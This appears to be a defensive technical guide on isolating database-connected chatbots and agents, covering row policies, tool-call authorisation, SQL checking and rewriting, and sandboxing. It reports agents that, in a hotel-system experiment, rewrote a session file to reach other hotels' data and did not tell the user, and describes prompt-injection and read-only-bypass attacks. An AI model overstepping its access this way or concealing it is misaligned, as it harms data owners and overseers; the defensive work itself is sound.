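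Baig and colleagues warn that such a leak leaves no trace in the audit log, because every query is correct. The first sign may be a complaint from a customer who briefly saw somebody else's orders. The fault comes and goes with the traffic, so a developer who tests alone will probably never see it.

They avoided the problem by opening a new connection for every request. They at first called the delay negligible, but later measured it at 638 milliseconds per connection, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They reached the database through a private network link, so a chatbot on a nearby server would lose less time. They now think it would be better to use a connection pool that resets the identity each time it hands out a connection, but they haven't built one.

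In PostgreSQL, the middleware can set the identity with `SET LOCAL`, which lasts only until the end of the current transaction. If the model's text ends the transaction early, as in the read-only tool described earlier, the identity disappears and the next query fails. The pool should also clear all remaining settings before reusing the connection. To test this, developers can send questions from two customers alternately through a pool with a single connection.

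### Why a list of permitted tools is not enough

Row policies protect only the database. If a support chatbot can also send email or issue refunds through a payment company, the deployer has to check permissions for those actions in the application.

Many developers start by choosing which tools the chatbot gets. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this capability gating and separates it from per-call authorisation, which decides whether this user may make this call with these values. Suppose the shop gives its chatbot a refund tool. Customer 5 may claim a refund for a parcel that never arrived, but using the tool to claim a refund on customer 6's order, or $5,000 for a $50 order, is theft. Capability gating can't block only the thefts, because all three requests use the same tool. Checking data types doesn't help either, because another customer's order number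 has the same format as the user's own.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three popular products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another library for building agents), and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. In each, he looked for a fixed check that examines the values the model supplies before a tool call runs and blocks the call in any doubtful case. All three let developers restrict the tools, but none included such a check by default.

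Stripe's toolkit can limit the kinds of action and the scope of the access key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies. LangChain supports human approval, but developers have to set it up. The audit covers particular versions of public code, not Stripe's own servers, which may contain further checks. Its findings aren't bugs in the usual sense, since these products leave authorisation to the developer.

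His remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The tool must be on the list, restricted values such as account numbers must be on an approved list, the amount must be a real number below a ceiling, and the call must have a key that prevents accidental repetition. ScopeGate blocks the call if any check fails or an error occurs. The operator must supply the approved lists, because a model that could add to them could approve its own request.

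In the main demonstration, a fixed tool call told the application to pay a merchant's earnings into an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code carried it out on a simulated payment system, and ScopeGate blocked it. The other tests had these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to slip past the checks | None got through |
| A model that revised its attack after each refusal, over 40 rounds | 29 forbidden calls, none got through |
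| 10 harmless calls | All allowed |

The prepared attempts exposed a fault in an earlier version of the program. The value "not a number" passed the check on amounts because it isn't greater than any ceiling, so the program now accepts only finite numbers within the range.

The tests mostly show that unusual spellings and data types didn't confuse the program, since it is easy to block an account number that isn't on a list with one entry. Ten harmless calls are also too few to estimate reliably how often the check would obstruct honest customers.

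A bigger limitation for the shop is that the paper's algorithm compares values with the operator's lists and doesn't look up who is logged in. That works for a merchant with one bank account, but each of the shop's 50,000 orders belongs to a particular customer. The shop would have to build a separate list for each session. Because the paper requires lists to stay unchanged during a conversation, an order that customer number 5 placed halfway through the chat would be missing from the list.

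A direct ownership check suits the shop better. Before the refund tool contacts the payment company, its code can look up the order through the chatbot's database role. If the order belongs to another customer, the row policy hides it and the tool stops. The code can also take the maximum refund from the same row, so the model doesn't set that limit either.

Checking each call matters more if the deployer uses a cheap model, as many do for heavy traffic. In a companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 low-cost models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials on average when the attack presented it as part of the task, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Mellafe Zuvic gives no margins of error for these averages, and some flagship models also did badly.

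### Isolation when the attacker controls the model

Baig and colleagues, as described earlier, assume that the attacker chooses every tool call and argument. Their system manages hotels, each of which is a tenant, and some of its users are responsible for several. The design has five parts:

- No tool has an argument that selects a hotel. A tool for reservations accepts a date and a status but no hotel number.
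- The list of permitted hotels comes only from a signed login token, and the server discards any other statement about identity that arrives with a request.
- Code below the tools adds the filter, so a developer who writes a new tool can't forget it.
- The filter covers every table in a query, including those that a join brings in.
- One function masks phone numbers, email addresses and birth dates in all results.

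If these parts work, nothing the model writes can affect which hotels' rows come back, even if an attacker controls the model. The argument also requires that all data pass through this path, that administrators assign the right hotels to each user, that nobody can alter the list after login, and that users never inherit each other's connections. The researchers call it a conditional argument, not a formal proof.

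The rule about joins was needed because the hotels share a register of returning guests. In one link between tables, 15.7% of rows pointed to a record that another hotel had created, so filtering only the first table would have revealed names and phone numbers from other hotels' records. PostgreSQL attaches policies to tables, so the shop gets this protection in every join if it has written a policy for each table.

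#### The test with and without a hotel number

To test the first part of the design, the researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. The agent worked for a user who was responsible for three hotels and currently dealing with one. The researchers counted any row from a different hotel as a leak. In one version, the reservation tool took a hotel number as an argument and checked that the user was entitled to it. In another, the tool did not have that argument. A third version kept the argument and added an instruction never to look at other hotels.

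Some trials used an ordinary request, such as comparing two hotels. When the hotel number was available, agents asked the tool for the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned it every time. Claude Opus 5 asked for it in all 18 of its trials, although it had resisted all 26 obvious injections. Three versions of GPT-5.6 always declined.

Without the argument, the tool returned another hotel's data in 12 of 56 trials, each time after the agent had tampered with the record of which hotel the session covered. That record was a plain file on the test computer, where some agents could run commands. Eleven of the 13 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of the 13 based on GPT-5.4-mini changed the file or wrote a new one, then called the tool again. None of them told the user.

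The file was a weakness of the test. The real system uses signed tokens, and its server rejected all seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credentials that the researchers sent. Still, the shop's first policy had the same flaw as the file, because the model could rewrite the setting that held the customer's identity. The 12 agents show that a model may do this without anyone asking it to forge anything.

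The version with an instruction produced no leaks in 33 trials, but the true rate could be as high as 10%. The result also depends on the model. The older GPT-5.4-mini followed obvious injections in 18 of 36 trials, while the GPT-5.6 versions followed none in 30, so a deployer's risk can change with a model update.

The experiment measures whether an agent stays within the current task, which is not quite what the guarantee covers. The guarantee is that users never receive rows from hotels they have no right to see. The user in the experiment had a right to see all three hotels, so even the version with a hotel number was safe by that standard. The distinction matters for staff but not for customer number 5, since a single customer's task and rights cover the same rows.

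#### Where the filter sits

The researchers compared two places for the filter. In the weaker design, a module in the application adds the filter to every query, but the database account can still read everything. A developer who forgets the filter gets an error, but code that bypasses the module can read every hotel's data. In the stronger design, the account can read only views that contain the filter, so the database rejects any query on the underlying table.

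They recommend the stronger design but run the weaker one, because the stronger one requires changes to the production database. They tested the stronger one only on a local copy. It was also faster for users with many hotels. At 20 hotels, a query took 1.5 seconds through the views and 10.1 seconds through the module. Most of that gap came from a missing index, which lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. The shop's case is simpler because it compares rows with a single customer number, but it should still have an index on that column of `orders`.

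Their agents call fixed tools and never write SQL, so the results don't transfer directly to agents that do. The weaker design can't work with SQL-writing agents because its module rejects any query that arrives as text. A deployer whose model writes SQL needs a filter inside the database.

The choice of database matters because MySQL, which the hotels use, has no row-level security, and the views rely on a session variable that any query can change. Microsoft's SQL Server can lock the user's identity for the life of a connection. Baig and colleagues say that PostgreSQL and SQL Server both support the stronger design directly. EDB's warning shows that this isn't true of an ordinary PostgreSQL setting, but using a signed value fixes this.

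### What these limits leave open

Even with every permission set correctly, an attacker can misuse what the user is allowed to do. If the chatbot can cancel orders, a planted instruction might make it cancel one of customer 5's orders. The policy would permit this because the row belongs to the logged-in customer. The model can also write a query that uses a lot of computing time, even if it returns only seven rows.

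PostgreSQL filters the rows before it adds them up, so a total requested by customer number 5 covers only that customer's orders. This mostly prevents the attack that combines permitted totals, described earlier with the customer who was alone in a postcode. The attack becomes possible again if the shop creates a view with wider rights so that the chatbot can answer questions about all customers, such as the average spending in a region.

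Refusing totals over small groups wouldn't prevent the subtraction, since both totals in that example covered many customers. The shop would do better to publish a few fixed figures instead of letting customers choose the groups.

Staff chatbots are the hardest case, because restricting the chatbot to a support employee's broad rights does little to limit a hijacked model. The shop can instead restrict each conversation to one customer. When the employee opens customer number 6's complaint in the ordinary support software, the middleware can set the conversation's identity to customer number 6, so a hijacked model can reach only that customer's data. The employee has to select the customer outside the chat, because an attacker who hijacked the model could otherwise make it select a different one.

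This doesn't work for an analyst who needs all the orders at once, but the shop can leave out names, addresses and delivery notes, which sales analysis rarely requires. Permissions still can't show whether an employee has a good reason for looking at a record, a limit that Siu and colleagues acknowledge.

Logs could help an investigator here, but only if they are detailed enough. The hotel system's log records which tables a query accessed but not which hotel's data, so a query about the wrong hotel looks the same as a query about the right one. The shop's log should record the employee, the customer whose records the session opened, and the complaint that was the reason for opening them.

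## Limiting which queries the model can send

Database permissions limit what a chatbot can reach, and the middleware can tighten that limit by restricting which queries it sends. This can stop some harmful commands that a row policy doesn't cover, and is especially useful on a database such as MySQL, which has no row-level security.

The deployer chooses how much freedom to give the model. In the strictest design, the model picks from a few tools with fixed queries. In a looser one, it fills in blanks in queries the developer has approved. In the loosest, it writes its own SQL, which a program checks. More freedom lets honest users ask more kinds of questions, but it also gives attackers more kinds of queries to try.

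### Fixed tools

The shop's `get_order(order_number)` is a fixed tool with a typed parameter, so the middleware accepts only a number as its argument. Customers can get answers only to questions the developer foresaw. An attacker who controls the model can choose the tool and the number, but if the code checks who owns each order, customer 5 can get only their own orders.

A tool with fixed queries can still be powerful. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server connects models to databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. Its six tools describe the available data, create, read, update and delete records, and run stored procedures. The model supplies the parameters, and an ordinary program writes the SQL. Microsoft deliberately didn't let the model freely translate questions into SQL, because models are most likely to make subtle errors in complex queries,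 which are often the ones users want help with. But if the shop enabled all six tools on `customers` with broad permissions, an attacker could delete records without the model writing any SQL.

Broad tools also make the model combine many small steps. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 open models do this, using 2,063 questions about 114 data files and 100 tools, most of which perform one operation, such as filtering rows or calculating an average. A hard question often needs more than 15 tool calls. For comparison, the models also answered the questions by writing unrestricted Python code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

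| Model | Easy, Python | Easy, tools | Hard, Python | Hard, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.8 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.8 | 91.5 | 82.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.4 | 65.5 | 46.9 | 7.5 |

Restricting the best model to fixed tools barely lowered its score on easy questions but lowered it by 24 percentage points on hard ones. The comparison may exaggerate the drop, because the researchers kept only questions on which several other models' Python programs agreed, and those questions are more likely to suit code. A developer can write a single tool for a common hard question, so that the model doesn't have to assemble the answer from 15 calls.

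Most of the shop's customers ask easy questions, so fixed tools suit them well. The shop should also offer only the tools they need, particularly if it uses a cheap model. In the same study, small models did best with a limited set of relevant tools.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version called the action selector. The model picks a predefined action and never sees the result, which goes straight to the user. For example, a support chatbot might return a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. Instructions in a delivery note can't influence the model because it never reads the note, but this also means the model can't summarise an order or answer questions about it.

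### Approved query templates

A query template is a developer's query with blanks for the model to fill. The shop might approve this one:

```sql
SELECT order_date, amount FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = :session_customer
  AND order_date BETWEEN :start_date AND :end_date;
```

The middleware takes `session_customer` from the login session, and the model supplies the dates. Customers, including attackers, can now ask about any period, but only for their own orders.

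Templates become riskier when a blank can hold something other than a value. The documentation in ScyllaDB's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* distinguishes basic parameters, which the database receives separately as values, from template parameters, which can stand for table names. The program inserts template parameters into the command before the database prepares it, so they are more exposed to injection. One example in the documentation returns every row of whichever table the model names. An attacker doesn't need an injection there, because naming a different table is enough. If the shop uses such a blank, its code should check the name against a short list of permitted tables.

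A single unchecked parameter can let an attacker bypass the other checks. Akamai found this flaw in a server that connects models to the Apache Doris database. The server checked the query but not the database name sent with it. It put that name in front of the query, and its validator examined only the first part of the combined text, so an attacker could put whole commands in the name.

### Free SQL and the parser

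Letting the model write any SQL query allows users to ask questions that no developer foresaw, which is the main reason to use text-to-SQL. It also lets an attacker use any part of SQL that a check can't block.

Many developers start by forbidding certain commands. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a design for an agent that writes SQL, blocks nine kinds of statement: insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace. A program could search the query text for these words, but it would block some harmless queries. If a support employee wants every delivery note that asks the driver to drop a parcel with a neighbour, the query has to contain the word "drop", so the program blocks it. A simple text search for "update" would also block any query that uses a column called `updated_at`. The program would also let through any harmful command missing from the list.

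A parser instead breaks the query down according to the grammar of SQL. It recognises "drop" in the employee's query as a value to search for, not a command. From the result, a checking program can enforce these rules:

1. The text contains exactly one command.
2. That command is a `SELECT`, and so is any command nested inside it.
3. Every table and column is on a permitted list.
4. Every function is on a permitted list.
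5. The program rejects anything that the parser doesn't fully understand.

Flaws in published tools show why these rules are needed. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a database server for agents. Its read-only mode checked whether the text started with `SELECT`, so an attacker could add more commands after the first. The AI assistant in pgAdmin, a program for managing PostgreSQL databases, had the flaw described earlier, in which a command in the model's text ends the read-only transaction. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12045*, an attacker could exploit this flaw by planting text in the database.

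The same fault, which Datadog Security Labs also describes, affected MCP's official PostgreSQL server. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, an article from a software vendor, reports that after Anthropic archived that server as unfit for production, people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week. The article also says that in July 2026 the security researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only modes in 14 SQL servers for agents.

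Other tools relied on incomplete lists of forbidden words:

- A supposedly read-only tool in Neuron, a library for building agents, required `SELECT` as the first word and searched for forbidden words. It missed a MySQL clause that writes query results to a file, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-67509 Detail*. With a privileged account and certain server settings, an attacker could place a file where the web server would publish it.
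- A MySQL tool examined by Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, combined a first-word test with a search for forbidden text. The search did not cover commands that rename tables, change settings, lock tables or stop other users' queries.
- Amazon's PostgreSQL server for agents failed to block a command that passes data to a program on the database machine. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) warns that this could let an attacker run operating-system commands on a self-managed database server.

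A list of permitted items is safer than a list of forbidden ones because its author only has to know what the chatbot needs. If a new version of the database adds a dangerous function, a list of permitted functions already excludes it, whereas somebody would have to add it to a list of forbidden functions. If the permitted list is too short, some questions will be rejected, which honest users can report.

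The checker should be a program, not the model that wrote the query. In an early test described in *Generating SQL with LLMs for fun and profit*, iamnotarobot prompted GPT-3.5 to label risky queries. The model labelled a request to make a user an administrator as risky, but labelled the same request as safe when the message said it was safe.

A parser can also fail if its grammar differs from the database's, because the two may interpret the same text differently. MySQL, for example, runs the contents of certain comments that other databases ignore. The middleware can reduce this danger by generating a new query from the parser's output and sending that instead of the model's original text. The checker also has to examine the whole query. The news site Forkast reported that in the tool Postgres MCP Pro, functions that read files on the server got past the checks when they appeared where a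 table name normally goes.

Forkast concludes that an application's parsers and allowlists are not security boundaries in the way that database permissions are. This is a sound warning against relying on a parser alone. AWS (2026) likewise calls a database role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database enforces it whatever SQL it receives. Checking queries in the application is still useful alongside such a role, since it can stop a harmful query that a mistaken grant would have allowed.

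### What a SELECT-only filter lets through

Many deployers would require only that every command be a `SELECT`. This prevents most direct changes to the data, but a `SELECT` can call functions, and some functions do more than return a value. If the shop had written a function `cancel_order()` for its staff, a `SELECT` that called it could cancel an order.

PostgreSQL's `set_config()` function can change the customer number in a plain session setting. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* reports that the forbidden list in Amazon's server omitted this function. A SELECT-only filter would also let it through.

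The filter also doesn't stop unauthorised reads. The earlier query for every customer's name and email address would pass because it is a valid `SELECT`.

*AgentNLQ* can also cap the number of rows per query, but a cap only slows the attacker down. With a limit of 100 rows, someone could copy all 10,000 customer records in 100 queries. A list of permitted tables helps protect tables the chatbot never needs, but it can't protect other customers' rows in `customers`, because customer number 5 has a legitimate reason to use that table.

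### Rewriting a request for every email address

Query rewriting deals with those reads. The middleware changes the model's query so that it can use only the rows the current user may see. Suppose customer number 5 asks for all email addresses, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT email FROM customers;
```

The rewriting program finds the table `customers` in the parsed query and replaces it with a subquery, a query nested inside another:

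```sql
SELECT email
FROM (SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 5) AS customers;
```

The inner query produces a temporary table containing only the row for customer number 5. The outer query reads the email column of that table, so the result contains one address instead of 10,000.

The middleware takes the customer number, in this case 5, from the login session and writes it into the query itself, so an attacker can't change it through a session setting. If the attacker claims to be customer 6, the model may add `WHERE customer_id = 6` to the outer query. The database then returns nothing, because no row can have both customer numbers.

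The rewriter has to replace every occurrence of every protected table, including those in joins and nested queries. In Pedro and colleagues' version, a configuration file lists the sensitive tables and the condition for each one. If the shop later adds a table of refunds and forgets to list it, the rewriter will leave that table unrestricted, so the checker should reject any table that has no entry. The rewriter also can't change the queries inside database functions or views, so a function that looks up customers by email would still return customer number 6's details.

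Rewriting queries has another weakness. To run a query faster, PostgreSQL may merge the subquery with the outer query, which could let it test an attacker's condition on a hidden row before it checks the customer number. If the condition causes an error, the error message may include a value from that row. Row-level security normally prevents this reordering. A deployer who relies on rewriting should keep detailed database errors away from the model and let queries call only a few functions.

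Both methods give the same answers to ordinary questions, but they can also produce misleading answers. If customer number 5 asks how many customers the shop has, the rewritten query returns 1. The prompt should tell the model that it sees only one customer's records, so that it doesn't present 1 as the shop's total.

### Loading the user's data in advance

The middleware can also fetch a customer's records before the conversation starts and put them in the prompt. The model can then often answer from that text without sending a query. In the shop, a fixed query would fetch customer number 5's contact details and seven orders. The developer writes that query, so the customer can't influence it.

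Preloading works well when each user has little data. The shop has 50,000 orders and 10,000 customers, or five orders per customer on average. If each order took 30 tokens, the average customer's orders would add 150 tokens to the prompt. All 50,000 orders would take 1.5 million tokens, so an analyst's chatbot can't work this way. Long prompts also cost more and slow down the answers. A list loaded at the start of a conversation won't include orders the customer places during it.

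In Pedro and colleagues' design, the model can still query the database if the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so a hostile customer can trigger a query by asking for something that isn't there. To get the full benefit of preloading, the shop should also remove the chatbot's access to the tables it has preloaded. If those tables hold everything the chatbot needs, it can do without a query tool.

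### LangShield

Pedro and colleagues combined these methods in LangShield, a set of extensions for LangChain. It adds three hooks, which are points in the query cycle where the middleware passes text to a function the developer supplies. The function can leave the text alone, change it or stop the process.

1. **Before the middleware fills in the prompt template**, a function can add the user's data.
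2. **After the model returns its SQL**, functions can check and rewrite the query.
3. **Before the model receives the query results**, a guard model can inspect them for planted instructions.

The researchers matched each defence with the seven attacks described earlier:

| Attack | Query checking | Query rewriting | Preloading | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table, with no rule against it | Yes | | | |
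| Change records, with no rule against it | Yes | | | |
| Read the whole users table, with no rule against it | | Yes | Yes | |
| Delete a table despite a rule in the prompt | Yes | | | |
| Read another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | | Yes | Yes | |
| Falsify an answer through planted text | | | | Yes |
| Run several queries through planted text | Yes | | | Yes |

Checking stops the attacks that change data, and rewriting stops those that read it. Neither can stop a falsified answer, because the chatbot sends a normal query in that attack. For the attack in the last row, checking blocks the `UPDATE` that changes the victim's email address, but the agent may still follow the planted text and send more `SELECT` commands.

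The two query defences add little delay. On a desktop computer, checking took an average of 0.7 milliseconds per query and rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds, using a Python parser that the researchers say they could make faster. Together they add less than three milliseconds to a chat reply that usually takes a second or more.

There is less evidence on how well these limits work. Pedro and colleagues report that the four defences together stopped every attack they had identified, but they measured a detection rate across many different prompts only for the guard model. They describe no test in which an attacker tried to write queries that the parser would misread, and flaws in published tools suggest that a determined attacker would try this.

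Dataherald, one of the five applications that the hired analysts attacked, provides some independent support for checking queries. Its code blocks write queries, and the analysts could not carry out either of the attacks that needed to change data, although they did falsify an answer. In the other four applications, they got the chatbot to change data with every model they tried.

LangShield doesn't set up database roles, because a deployer has to do that in the database, not in LangChain. The researchers still recommend minimal privileges. Their list of advice to developers starts with using parameterised queries or fixed interfaces instead of letting the model write SQL.

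### An SQL agent in four designs

LangShield leaves the usual query cycle in place. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ask whether a different design could keep hostile text from influencing an agent's actions. Their principle is that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

One of their ten case studies is a data analysis agent that chooses among several databases, writes SQL, and runs Python code to analyse the results and draw charts. It can revise its queries and code until it has enough information to answer. The attacker may write the question or plant text in the database. They may want to steal, change or destroy data, run code on the server, or exhaust its resources.

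In the baseline design, the agent has full access to the databases and can run any Python code, so people who know neither SQL nor Python can explore the data freely. But an attacker can also direct the agent through a hostile question or a planted record, and the only protection is filters that the attacker may be able to bypass.

The next design keeps the query results away from the model. The model writes the SQL and the analysis code before the query runs, and the code then turns the results into the answer or chart. A planted delivery note therefore can't give the model instructions, but a hostile user's question still can, because the model has to read the question to write the query. For the shop, this design protects employees from customers' notes but does not protect other customers from customer number 5.

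#### What the agent loses when it can't see the results

Under this design, the agent can't use query results to correct its mistakes. Suppose an analyst asks how much customers in Germany spent last year, and most of the addresses list the country as "Deutschland". The model writes a query for "Germany", which finds only a few of the customers. An agent with access to the results might respond to the low count by checking some addresses and correcting the query. If the results are hidden, the agent will produce a chart with a total that is far too low.

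The agent can still write a single query and analyse or chart the results, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it can no longer check whether the data answers the question. The design therefore works best when the user knows the data well enough to spot a wrong result.

A deployer can restore some of the lost feedback by returning only information that can't carry instructions. The middleware might return the number of rows, or replace a database error with a fixed code for "no such column". Text is harder to make safe. The tools that K and colleagues built return results such as an average directly, but save tables to a file and give the model only the file's name. They also return error messages of up to 500 characters, which limits data leaks but leaves more than enough room for a planted instruction.

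When the task depends on the text itself, the shop can use what the paper calls the map-reduce pattern. Suppose an employee wants to know how many failed deliveries involved a dog. The middleware sends each delivery note to a separate model that has no tools and may answer only yes or no. An ordinary program then counts the answers. A planted instruction can change the answer for its own note but not for the others.

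The objection in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* to predefined queries, described earlier, applies to the action selector but not to the design with hidden results, which lets the model write a new query for every question.

#### Sandboxes, approvals and filters

The third design runs the Python code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect no loss of usefulness, but the agent's charts can still reveal data from the database. They consider a sandbox less necessary for SQL, because it is a specialised language and databases have their own access controls. The flaw in Amazon's server shows that the need for a sandbox depends on the database account's privileges, since a PostgreSQL account with enough privileges can start programs on the machine.

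The last design adds approvals or filters at each step. Asking the user to approve every query and data transfer is impractical, because an agent may need many of both to answer one question. It also lets a hostile user approve their own attack. Automatic filters need no approval, but they block some legitimate requests and miss some attacks.

Another pattern from the same paper suits the shop's customer chatbot. The model turns the customer's message into a query, and the middleware removes the message before the model writes its answer. In the paper's example, a customer asks for the price of a car and also tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. When the model writes the reply, its input includes the price but not the customer's attempt at persuasion. This keeps the customer from influencing the wording of the answer, but the customer can still influence the query.

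### The layered defence of 2026

In a later article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Pedro and colleagues present LangShield's four defences as layers that developers can add with modest effort. They aim to contain attacks and don't expect perfect protection. A filter first compares each query with a list of permitted operations. The rewriter then restricts the remaining queries to the current user's data. Preloading removes the need for some queries, and the guard model inspects the results of the others.

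The researchers also see value in simple application limits, such as running only one query per message or having the code reject write queries. Limiting prompt length makes some attacks harder but doesn't reliably prevent them. The researchers don't consider GPT-4's greater resistance in their tests reliable either, and call it incidental because it didn't stop a determined attacker.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. The filter and the rewriter both need to read the model's SQL correctly, and if they share a parser, a query that the parser misreads may get past both. Preloading doesn't depend on the parser, but it stops such a query only if the shop has also removed the chatbot's access to the table. A narrow database role with row policies fails for different reasons than a parser does, so the shop should put it beneath these layers. According to the article, privilege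 boundaries outside the model remain necessary, although they aren't among its four layers.

The shop can avoid most of this work for its customers by using a few fixed tools and preloaded orders. Its analysts need free-form SQL, so for them it should combine a database role with narrow permissions and a checker that permits only listed tables and functions.

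## Isolating the code and queries that the model runs

Isolation limits the damage that the model's code and queries can do to the machine running the code, the network around it and the database's capacity. Permissions and query checks don't limit how much work a permitted query causes or what a Python script can do on the machine that runs it.

Isolation doesn't protect data that the query was allowed to read. Suppose a shop's analysts have a chatbot that writes SQL and runs Python to draw charts. If the chatbot's database role can read every order, a hijacked model can put every order into a chart, however well the shop has isolated the Python code.

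### A read-only copy of the database

Many companies keep a standby, a second database server that continuously receives changes from the main one. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, users can query the standby, but it rejects every command that changes rows, tables or permissions.

If the shop connects the analysts' chatbot to a standby, an attacker can't use the chatbot's queries to delete orders or replace a customer's email address there. A SELECT-only filter would allow a `SELECT` that calls the shop's `cancel_order()` function, but the query fails on the standby because the function has to change a row.

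Some deployers instead use a read-only setting on the main server. PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* describes this setting as the default for new transactions, and a session can override it, whereas no command can turn off the restriction on a standby. The flawed tools described earlier opened a read-only transaction, but a command in the model's text could end it.

A standby still leaves some gaps:

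- Database functions can still act outside the standby. If one of them logs in to the main server with a saved password, the chatbot may be able to write through it.
- If the main server fails and the standby takes over, existing sessions stay connected and can start writing. The chatbot's role therefore shouldn't have write permissions either.
- The model can still change session settings, so a row policy that trusts a plain setting is as weak on the standby as on the main server.

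A standby also takes heavy queries off the main server, but its data is slightly out of date. A long query can delay incoming changes further, so administrators can set a maximum delay, after which the standby cancels the query. Making the main server keep old row versions for longer can prevent many of these cancellations, but then a hostile query on the standby can make the main server's tables grow.

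### Time limits and row caps

Suppose the analysts' chatbot forgets to link two tables, or an attacker asks it not to:

```sql
SELECT c.customer_id, o.amount
FROM customers AS c CROSS JOIN orders AS o;
```

The database pairs each of the 10,000 customers with each of the 50,000 orders, which gives 500 million rows. If it produces 10 million rows per second, the query runs for 50 seconds. At 50 bytes per row, the result is 25 gigabytes, which could exhaust the middleware's memory. The table shows how each limit affects this query and one that only counts the pairs.

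| Query | No limit | Cap of 100 rows | Two-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all pairs | 500 million rows after 50 seconds | 100 rows almost at once | Cancelled after up to 20 million rows |
| Count all pairs | One row after 50 seconds | One row after 50 seconds | Cancelled with no result |

The shop needs both the row cap and the time limit. The cap doesn't help with the count, because the result is a single row, and the time limit alone lets the first query produce millions of rows. The cap has to be a `LIMIT` clause in the query, because if the middleware fetches the whole result and then shortens it, the database has already done all the work.

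PostgreSQL has no time limit by default, so a deployer who never sets one has no protection. Its manual advises against setting the limit in the server's configuration file, because it would then apply to every session, including the shop's overnight reports. The shop can set it for the chatbot's role instead, along with a limit on simultaneous connections:

```sql
ALTER ROLE analyst_bot SET statement_timeout = '2s';
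ALTER ROLE analyst_bot CONNECTION LIMIT 4;
```

A timer in the middleware isn't enough unless it also cancels the query. Otherwise the middleware stops waiting while the database keeps working.

With row policies, customer number 5 can see only one customer and seven orders, so the example query returns seven rows and is harmless. But a query that joins ten copies of `orders` without a condition still produces 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 282 million. A customer chatbot that writes SQL therefore needs these limits too.

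#### Many queries at once

Suppose an attacker sends 100 of the counting queries at once to a server with eight processor cores. Each query's time limit starts when the command arrives, so the server cancels all 100 about two seconds later. Until then, a legitimate query has to share the cores with them, so one that needs 50 milliseconds of computing time takes about 0.6 seconds. A script that sends another 100 queries every two seconds can keep the server this slow indefinitely.

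The connection limit allows only four of the queries to run at a time. If each uses one core, the other four cores remain free for the website. But if the middleware queues the rest, an analyst who asks a question just after the attack starts may wait 50 seconds for a free connection. The middleware should allow each user only one running query and a limited number per minute. An attacker with several accounts could still take up several connections.

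The attacker might also put many queries into one string. Since version 13, PostgreSQL has applied the time limit separately to each statement in such a string, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for its settings. A hundred queries of 1.9 seconds each could occupy a connection for more than three minutes. Version 17 added a time limit for whole transactions, which is also off by default, according to postgresqlco.nf's *transaction_timeout*. The attacker could probably restart that count by including a command that ends the transaction.

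A database session can change its own time limit for queries. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows how an attacker could set this limit to one millisecond on a pooled connection. Later queries on that connection, including those from other users, then fail if they take longer. Narrow permissions don't prevent this, and an attacker could also remove the limit.

The corrected version of the tool sends each query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one command, and closes the connection after every call. Alternatively, the middleware can reset the limit before each query, but it still has to send one command at a time. Otherwise, the model's text could include a command that changes the limit before the query runs.

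Two seconds is enough to look up an order, but an analyst's yearly report may need a minute. The shop can set a longer time limit for analysts on the standby without slowing the website.

### A separate container for generated code

Language models often make arithmetic mistakes, so many agents write and run a program to get an exact result, as Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* explains. If the application runs that program on its own server without restrictions, anyone who can steer the model may be able to take over the server.

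Invicti's *When your AI chatbot does more than chat* demonstrates the first steps of an attack on a test chatbot. The chatbot listed its four tools when asked, including one that ran Python. When asked to print the current directory with that tool, it ran the code on the server. Invicti sells a scanner for such flaws and used its own test application, so the demonstration doesn't show how common the flaws are.

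NVIDIA advises developers not to pass a model's output to functions that run text as code, such as Python's `exec` and `eval`. It warns that filters around these functions are unreliable because an attacker can disguise the command. It recommends that the application instead match the model's output to a fixed set of permitted functions, and use an isolated sandbox if it has to run generated code.

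The simplest sandbox is a separate process under an operating-system account that can open very few files. A container isolates the code more by giving it its own file system and network connections. It normally shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let the code escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which separates the code more strongly, but it usually takes longer to start.

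The container also needs limits on memory, processor time and running time, since the database's time limit can't stop an endless loop in Python. The shop should delete the container after each conversation so that one user's code can't leave files for the next user.

Developers can easily undo this protection. Some run the generated code inside the chatbot's own process, where it can read the database password from memory. Others give the container administrator rights or access to folders on the host.

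Running Python in a container doesn't restrict the commands that the database runs. The command in the earlier AWS warning, which starts a program, is a form of `COPY TO`. PostgreSQL permits `COPY TO` on a standby, so the shop can't rely on a read-only copy of the database to block the command. It has to make sure the chatbot's database role lacks the privilege to start programs.

### No credentials inside the container

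If the container holds a password or an access key, an attacker can use it to reach other systems. The flaw in a tool for Amazon's cloud, described earlier, could cause harm beyond the developer's machine. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that the attacker might also be able to list or open any cloud storage that the tool's configured credentials can access.

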